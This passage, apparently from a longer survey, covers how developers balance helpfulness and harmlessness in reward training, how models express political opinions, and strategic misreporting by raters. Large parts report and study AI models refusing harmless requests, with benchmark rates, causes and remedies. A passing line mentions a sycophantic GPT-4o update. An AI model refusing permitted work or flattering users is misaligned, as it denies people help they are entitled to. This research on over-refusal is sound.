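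On the same jailbreak test, the average score across the final set was higher for the harmful answer in 17.6% of the 187 pairs, with 66.1% agreement on helpfulness. Using the 10th percentile of the scores lowered these figures to 15.0% and 65.7%. The cautious categorical model still had the lowest error rate, at 13.4%, but only by three pairs. The new method has a clearer advantage over the ordinary reward model, which it beat even when using the average score. It also adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

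### How developers combine the two aims

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic models trained with RLHF on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which were significantly more harmless than models trained only for helpfulness. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), developers using standard RLHF generally train one reward model for both aims or combine the outputs of two by rule of thumb. Its proposed method trains a separate model of harm and withholds the finished language model unless it passes a safety test on new data.

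HH-RLHF remains popular. Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and over 500 public reward models trained on it. Those numbers don't measure how many commercial developers still pool such ratings, but at least two large ones have kept the two aims separate. One is Meta, which used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety in its experiment with heart reactions.

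Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI also used separate rewards for GPT-5. One reward model scores a response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and another scores how well the response follows OpenAI's written safety policy. The reward is the two scores multiplied together.

Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores can favor a different answer from averaging them. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a safe alternative scores 0.5 and 1. A weighted average that gives helpfulness 73% of the weight, its share of HH-RLHF, favors the harmful answer by 0.66 to 0.64. Multiplying the scores gives the harmful answer 0 and the safe one 0.5.

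Yuan and colleagues report that the new training made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. They compared it with OpenAI's earlier training, which rewarded correct refusals, so the gains don't measure how much pooling the ratings would have hurt performance. The new reward also gives a refusal little credit unless it includes an explanation or a safe alternative.

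## Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal happens when a model declines a request that it could have answered helpfully and safely. In 2023, for example, a post on the forum Hacker News reported that Claude 2.1 had refused to help with "How do I kill a Python process?", an ordinary question about stopping a running program. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites this among the early complaints. A developer can always eliminate over-refusal by training a model to answer everything, including dangerous requests. Over-refusal therefore looks like a poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and some researchers have applied voting theory to it by treating each objective as a voter.

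### How often models refuse

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe questions made with small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. It classes a response as a partial refusal if the model objects but also gives some kind of answer.

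| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partially refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 (without its system prompt) fully refused the same share of unsafe questions, but Llama 2 refused more than twice as many harmless ones. GPT-4 was better at telling the two kinds apart, and a different balance between the objectives would not explain that.

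Cui and colleagues built a larger test by having a language model write dangerous requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. Across 32 models, those that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of about 1,000 especially hard prompts, while the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. These rates are higher than in everyday use because the researchers chose prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Some of the improvement also reduced safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57.4% to 12.7% over three versions, but the last version refused only 62% of dangerous requests.

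Recent results vary enormously with the choice of prompts:

| Harmless requests | Models | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own test of sensitive topics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% |
| XSTest | Several recent models | 0.4–2.8% |
| FalseReject, a newer and harder test | Several recent models | 15.2–45.2% |
| Hard prompts from OR-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% |
| Workplace actions an agent should take | Many models, combined | 28.1% |
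| Legitimate biology research | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong review that gives 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. In the agent test, *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. The biology result comes from *RefusalBench* (2026), in which three models refused more than half of the legitimate requests.

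The other three rows come from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by a separate classifier that screens requests. Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4%. This helps explain why users still run into blocks even though Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

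The contrast was sharper for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. But according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterward. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that an independent tester saw switches on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no switches in more than 95% of sessions. A switch is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer.

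### Why models refuse harmless requests

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* traced the evasiveness of the company's earlier models to crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The workers may have been judging correctly, since they were comparing responses for harm, and an evasive response usually does less harm than a detailed one. The question gave them no reason to mark a response down for being evasive.

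Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to words like "kill" and ignores the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, but Meta has not published the data needed to check this. The explanation fits one of their examples less well. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". Its answer mentions the game, so the model had apparently learned too broad a rule.

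Gaps in the ratings can have the same effect. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an OpenAI model that refused every harmless request in the test set. Annotators had rated four responses to each prompt, but those responses included a bad refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up 1% of its training data. After the researchers added a refusal to the rated responses for every harmless prompt, a newly trained model no longer refused everything.

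A different voting rule would hardly have helped, because there were few ratings of bad refusals to count. Disagreement among annotators wasn't the cause either, because a single annotator who rated equally few bad refusals would have led to the same model.

Mu and colleagues also warn that annotators rely on their own assumptions when instructions are vague. In one experiment, when judging responses to messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

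A rule that covers only whether to refuse creates further problems. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one outright. Since both requests were for the same information, at least one of the decisions was wrong.

### Three remedies

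Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if a prompt was flagged as risky or a response scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This avoids the conflict between labels in the experiment that pooled helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. But Llama 2 had the highest over-refusal rate in XSTest, so separating the scores was not enough to prevent over-refusal. One likely reason is that the helpfulness score was not used on flagged prompts, where refusing is an easy way to get a high safety score.

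OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the method that Mu and colleagues propose, break a written policy into simple statements that an AI grader can check, such as "the response refuses" or "the response judges the user". The method adds the results to an ordinary helpfulness score:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Most φ are the grader's estimates of the probability that a particular statement is true. The researchers fit the weights w so that responses rank in the order the policy calls for. If the model refuses a harmless request during training, it loses reward immediately, even if no annotator has rated such a refusal.

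Members of the research team compared three versions of a large model without knowing which was which:

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Responses free of unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| Human safety ratings added | 15.3% | 100% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 3.0% | 97.3% |

The rules avoided most of the over-refusal that came with human safety ratings, but they let through some unsafe content. When the researchers added the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety ratings, over-refusal in a smaller model fell by about 16 percentage points, although the human ratings were the same.

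OpenAI introduced safe completions in GPT-5 in August 2025. This approach grades an answer by what it would enable rather than by a guess about the user's intent. The older policy was to refuse anything that resembled advice for wrongdoing. The test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model can describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. It can also give a partial answer without operational details instead of having to choose between a full answer and a refusal.

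Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On a four-point scale, helpfulness rose only slightly for harmless requests but by more than a point for malicious ones. Part of the larger gain came from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2. On 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

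Safe completions therefore seem to help more with borderline requests than with plainly harmless ones. They can also make a model more restrictive. For example, GPT-5 declined the engineering-style fireworks question that o3 had answered and pointed the user to professional standards. A licensed technician might reasonably call the refusal excessive.

### Wrong estimates and wrong weights

A simple model can separate errors in measuring harm from errors in weighing it. Suppose a system answers a request if

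helpfulness − w × estimated harm

is above zero, and refuses otherwise. Let w be 2, and let the answer to a harmless request have a helpfulness of 1. If the system misjudges the harm as 0.6, the score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so it refuses. Correcting the estimate to 0.01 raises the score to 0.98.

The developer could instead change the rule and keep the estimate. The table shows the results for this request and for a dangerous one with the same helpfulness and a harm of 0.9.

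| Rule | Harmless request, harm misjudged as 0.6 | Dangerous request, harm 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 2 | −0.2, refuses | −0.8, refuses |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 0.4, answers | 0.1, answers |
| Weighted sum, w = 1.5 | 0.1, answers | −0.35, refuses |
| Refuse if harm is above 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refuse if harm is above 0.7 | Answers | Refuses |

Lowering w to 1 lets the dangerous request through, and a threshold of 0.5 still blocks the harmless one. A weight of 1.5 or a threshold of 0.7 gets both right, so the rule does matter. But these settings work only because the system estimates more harm from the dangerous request than from the harmless one. Suppose another dangerous request is worded so innocently that the system estimates its harm at 0.4. If its answer would be equally helpful, no weight or threshold would make the system refuse it and still answer the harmless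 request, whose estimated harm is 0.6. Multiplying helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI does, has the same limit.

Real models do seem to get the order wrong. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate biology requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. The reversal came from four subfields involving design. If the requests were about equally useful, none of these rules could produce that pattern from accurate harm estimates.

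Mu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of measurement alone. When they used larger graders and changed nothing else, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. The smallest grader judged 43.8% of the policy's statements correctly, and the largest 93.6%.

Good evidence also supports the instruction test. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%, while full refusals of unsafe ones fell by only 2 points. Meta dropped the prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticized it. The effect of clearer instructions to raters is less certain. The annotators behind the 15.3% figure already had detailed guidelines and months of practice, so vague wording probably can't explain most of the gap between their ratings and the rule-based rewards.

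Changing the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones has mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, the models generally refused more harmless requests, though some were also safer. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

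Better measurement therefore seems to explain most of the improvement on plainly harmless requests, and clearer instructions much of the rest. Developers usually changed several things at once, so this is a judgment. The trade-off matters most where measurement is still poor. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. The classifiers still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, which a wider margin alone would not have achieved.

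### Can objectives be treated as voters?

Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters that compare responses. They argue that respecting unanimous preferences matters more when the voters are principles than when they are people, because a few principles will often agree, while a large group of raters rarely does.

This part of voting theory applies well here. No principle favors lecturing the user about violence over explaining how to stop a Python process, so a reward model that scores the lecture higher is wrong whatever the weights are. Hollender and Kraiczy propose spreading comparisons more evenly as a remedy. This resembles how OpenAI repaired the model that refused everything, although nobody has shown that their theorem explains that case.

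Majority rule is a poor way to combine an AI's principles. Suppose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each get one vote on a request for bomb-making instructions. Accurate instructions would win two to one against a refusal that falsely claims ignorance. If the developer split harmlessness into separate principles about violence, crime and weapons, the refusal would win three to two. Principles have no moral claim to an equal vote, as people do, and their number depends on how someone wrote the list.

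Voting rules also usually work from rankings alone, because there is no agreed unit for comparing one person's benefit with another's. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and his result depends on this restriction. A developer who can estimate how harmful and how helpful an answer would be, and is willing to choose w, is not restricted to rankings.

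People still have to choose w, however. An and Du point out that a constitution for a model is itself a matter of social choice, since someone must decide whose principles it contains and how to settle conflicts between them. People can reasonably disagree about how much risk is acceptable in answering a question about virology, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters sometimes split over whether a model should answer or refuse. Such disagreement can't justify refusing the Python question, because with its harm correctly estimated at 0.01, the system would refuse only if w were at least 100.

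## Whose opinions language models express

People can disagree about immigration or the death penalty without anyone being wrong about the facts. If a chatbot regularly takes one side, its developer can't correct it by checking its answers against the facts, and users on the other side can reasonably ask why their views counted for less. Of the documented failures, skewed opinion is therefore the strongest candidate for a failure of aggregation. The agreement test supports this, because a model can't favor one group's opinions over another's if everyone holds the same ones.

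Disagreement is necessary for an aggregation failure, but it does not prove that one occurred. A skew in the opinions a model expresses could come from the pretraining text, the choice of raters, the rule that combines their ratings, or optimization that turns a modest lead for one opinion into a single answer. Strictly speaking, only a fault in the rule would be an aggregation failure.

### The first opinion surveys of models

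Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls by the Pew Research Center. They recorded the probability that a model gave each option and compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N options, their similarity score is

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to make the two distributions match. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question with two options. A model that splits evenly scores 0.9, and a model that always gives the majority's answer scores only 0.6.

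The table compares two OpenAI models, one with only pretraining and one that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model was less similar to every group in the table, but it moved furthest from conservatives and people with low incomes. Part of the drop in similarity occurred because the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. The groups it resembled most also resembled the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hasn't said who rated answers for its commercial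 models.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could also differ greatly from opinion in those countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it.

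The model's answers moved closer to Russian opinion when it was asked how a Russian would answer, but not when the questions were translated into Russian. The answers it gave for a Russian sometimes reflected stereotypes. For example, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer 74% of the time when answering as a Russian.

Durmus and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This suggests that the raters did not cause all of the skew.

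### Survey answers and ordinary writing

Few people give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey, and a model's survey answers may not predict what it writes elsewhere. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. All ten models in the study often failed to pick an option when the prompt didn't tell them to.

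They then had two models take a clear position in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 23, and neither switched in the other direction. Small changes in the question's wording could also move a model further across the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The survey results from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how those models answered ordinary requests.

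Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test, *IssueBench*. They combined 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Eight models from late 2024 each had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini was consistently positive or negative on 111 of them and consistently neutral on most of the others. Some one-sidedness is welcome, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But the models also consistently favored gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans.

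The researchers had data on US voters' views on 20 issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them, but on half they were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, but the share of the models' texts opposing it was about 50 percentage points higher than the share supporting it. Even with an all-Democratic panel, a model that reflected its members' views in proportion would not produce that result.

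### Current models

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked several chatbots political questions and recorded which side's arguments they gave. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
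|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's one purely right-leaning answer was 3% of its total, so the test had only about 30 questions, and a different selection could change the percentages noticeably. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to explain easily by the choice of questions, and it shows that a capable model need not lean strongly.

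Developers can also set a model's position directly. The Decoder notes that Grok's position on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched the public position of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. The Decoder infers that someone had intervened. If so, Grok's position did not result from a rule for combining ratings.

In October 2026, researchers asked two newer models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Since the models had to pick a candidate, the old objection to forced answers applies here too. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models also searched the web, and Grok's search results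 included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, so the sources it found may have contributed to its picks.

These leanings are unlikely to come from ignorance of other people's views. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to predict how the opinions of European groups differ from the national average. The models got the direction right 79–83% of the time, counting answers of "no difference" as half right.

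### A 60–40 split

A small example can separate the four possible sources. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 between two answers to a contested question, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. A Bradley-Terry fit scores the majority's answer higher by log(60/40), about 0.41 points. Training to the ideal solution then multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5^β. The middle column of the table shows the result, and the other two show what happens if pretraining has already made the model favor one answer.

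| Optimization strength β | Majority's answer starts at 10% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 5 | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

As in the earlier 73–27 example, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer matches the raters' split at β = 1 and almost never gives the minority's answer under strong optimization. But weak optimization isn't a reliable fix, because it leaves a model's bias from pretraining in place.

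Most other voting rules would make the result more one-sided. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would give the majority's answer 100% of the time, and so would a maximal lottery. Keeping only the majority verdict on each pair has the same effect, since it makes a 60–40 split look unanimous. Only a proportional rule, which gives each answer a share equal to its support, would keep the minority's answer at 40%.

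Suppose 60% of the raters chose an answer that only 40% of the public prefers. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 5, training on these raters makes it give that answer 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a representative panel. Strong optimization turns a 20-point error in recruitment into a 76-point difference in the model's behavior. A proportional rule would limit the difference to 20 points but couldn't remove it.

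Weighting the raters could remove it, as pollsters do when a sample has too few older people. Suppose 75% of the raters are young, and 70% of the young raters but only 30% of the older ones choose the answer, which gives the 60% in the example. If only 25% of the public is young, the developer can count each older rater's vote nine times as much as a younger rater's, which lowers support to 40%. The case therefore passes the rule test. But the developer needs to know the raters' ages and have enough older raters, and InstructGPT had almost none over 65.

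Proportional answers also have drawbacks. A model that argued for the death penalty in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest would match the public on average, but each user would hear only one side. Covering both sides in one answer would often serve users better.

### How opinions change during training

The text a model is pretrained on affects the opinions it expresses. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that BERT models were generally more socially conservative than GPT models. It suggested that this was because books made up much of the text used to train early models, while later ones learned mostly from the web.

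Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, had AI models classify samples of the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset:

| Data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (four datasets) | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 6.3 |
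| Preference training of OLMo 3 | 4.5 |

The researchers also measured the models' positions on eight policy issues. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way after pretraining as it did after each later stage, but less strongly. Across the models, positions in the data correlated with those in the answers at an average of 0.88.

That figure suggests a cause but can't establish one. It rests on only eight issues, and positions in the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model could therefore match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on.

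*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about later training because the researchers controlled the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on example answers, then trained them on preferences. At each step they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning on examples doesn't combine votes, but it quickly changed the opinions models expressed, in a direction that depended on the examples. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with OpenAI models, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Examples in another dataset, Alpaca, were mostly supportive, and training on them raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

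Preference training on two common datasets, including HH-RLHF, had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems too strong, since support on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. They say the changes were generally small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style.

To test this explanation, they built a dataset of answer pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization changed the model's positions substantially, especially when the preferred answer matched the model's existing lean. Ordinary RLHF with the same preferences barely changed them, probably because of the penalty for departing from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

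These results suggest that the shift in OpenAI's later models toward the views of liberal and wealthier groups, seen in the 2023 comparison, may not have come from raters' votes. Those models had learned from example answers as well as ratings.

Reward models can lean politically too. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several public reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones. The lean was stronger in larger models, though their training data also differed. Röttger and colleagues cite this research as evidence that training a model to be truthful tends to make it lean left. If so, a model could lean politically even if its raters never expressed a political preference.

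The evidence suggests that the direction of a model's opinions comes mostly from the text it imitates, and preference training can strengthen or narrow those opinions. The main studies comparing training stages used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the balance may differ in the largest commercial models.

### The answers raters never see

Bhatia's finding that paired answers rarely differ in position points to a problem that arises before raters choose between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters who want their faith affirmed can't express that preference.

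To measure the problem, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers to each. The answers varied along two dimensions that explain much of the difference in values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

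People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Raising the randomness of the output didn't reliably help. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

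The wider range also made preferences easier to learn. The researchers had an AI judge always prefer one kind of value, then trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers, even sets from 21 different models, expressed the value hardly more than before. When models were trained on the more diverse sets, the judge preferred them to the originals about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labeled the data and graded the results, so the experiment shows how much the choice of answers matters but not how well the method would work with human raters.

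The team then used diverse sets to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of about 2,600 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the dataset's raters showed almost no overall preference for agreeable answers.

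No voting rule can choose an answer that raters weren't offered, so a narrow set of answers fails the rule test. Adding an answer can sometimes affect the result more than changing the rule. Suppose raters again split 60 to 40 between answers A and B, so that every standard rule chooses A. If a balanced answer is added, 25 of the 60 who prefer A to B rank it first, and the other 35 rank it second, as do the 40 who prefer B. The balanced answer beats A by 65 to 35 and B by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins under Borda count.

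### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public what principles a model should follow, instead of having people rate individual answers. The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a constitution, and trained a model to follow it.

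*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, so public input doesn't have to make a model less capable. But good performance doesn't show that the public's principles changed the model's behavior, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles.

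The process also leaves the problem of the 60–40 split unsolved. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose govern everyone. A principle with 60% support can enter the constitution in full and exclude a rival with 40% support. The researchers also apply their own judgment to the public's votes when they merge and rewrite the proposals.

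For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its existing Model Spec. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Rewards can still train a model to depart from the written rules, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

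## Raters and voters who misreport on purpose

The cases so far assume that people report what they really prefer. But when people disagree about how a model should behave, some of them may get a result they like better by lying. A rule for combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others report. Deliberate misreporting should be a clear example of an aggregation failure, because the motive comes from disagreement and a different rule could remove it, but most of the evidence that misreporting threatens RLHF is theoretical.

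### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose five raters decide how formal a chatbot should be. They want levels of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the developer uses the mean, 3.4. If the last rater reports 13 instead of 5, the mean rises to 5, exactly what that rater wants. The median, or middle report, is 3 either way. A rater who misreports can only leave the median unchanged or move it away from what they want. If the rater who wants 2 reports 13, for example, the median rises to 4.

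Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median is strategyproof (no one can gain by lying) when the options lie on a line and each person prefers results closer to their own ideal. Responses to a prompt rarely fit on such a line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that if people can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, any rule that doesn't use chance either lets someone gain by lying or lets one voter always decide.

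Borda count, which standard reward fitting follows, is easy to manipulate. In the earlier example with five voters and three colors, red beat blue by 7 points to 6, although three voters ranked blue first. If two of those three falsely rank red last, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, cite research documenting strategic voting in Kiribati, where some elections use Borda count. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, whose version gives lower places a smaller share of the points.

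### How much harm one labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. In its model, each of k labelers values a response by a weighted sum of its features and compares n fixed pairs of responses. Honest labelers choose according to their true weights, with Bradley-Terry noise, while strategic labelers choose as if they had different weights, to get a final model they prefer. The developer wants the highest average value across all labelers.

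One of the paper's examples has two labelers and two features, which could be detail and warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response a has 0.5 of each, while response b has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Response a has the higher total value, 1 to 0.75. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, a appears worthless to them, and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeler gains 0.25 from the lie, and the second loses 0.5.

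Kleine Buening and colleagues study a method that estimates each labeler's values separately and adds them up. They prove that a single strategic labeler can make the method's result almost worthless. Suppose nine labelers value response a at 1 and b at 0, while a tenth values a at 0 and b at 0.01. If the tenth can make b look worth 9.1, the method chooses b, and the total value falls from 9 to 0.01.

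This worst case requires that one labeler can claim to care as much as all the others combined. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, so a labeler who provides 1% of the comparisons for every pair of responses can change a response's average win rate by at most 1 percentage point.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value an eleventh response at 0.99. Choosing the eleventh response would give a total value of 9.9, but choosing any labeler's favorite would give about 1.

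A strategyproof method can't reliably find that shared second choice. An extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such a method can only follow one labeler, choose between two responses fixed in advance, or pick among such procedures at random. If there are many responses, a pair fixed in advance probably won't include the shared second choice. With 1,000 labelers, the method guarantees only a thousandth of the best value, although real preferences usually overlap far more than in this example.

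To avoid this limit, the researchers add an assumption and use a median. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, allowing for every value within those margins.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The added assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so raters in effect decide by majority vote whether to have more or less of each feature. Someone who likes warmth gains nothing by exaggerating how much they like it, since that doesn't change the sign of their weight. Real responses often break this assumption. In the two-labeler example, the developer can get more detail only by giving up warmth.

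Even under the assumption, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can change a sign. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most a labeler can gain by lying is

κ · √(d / n),

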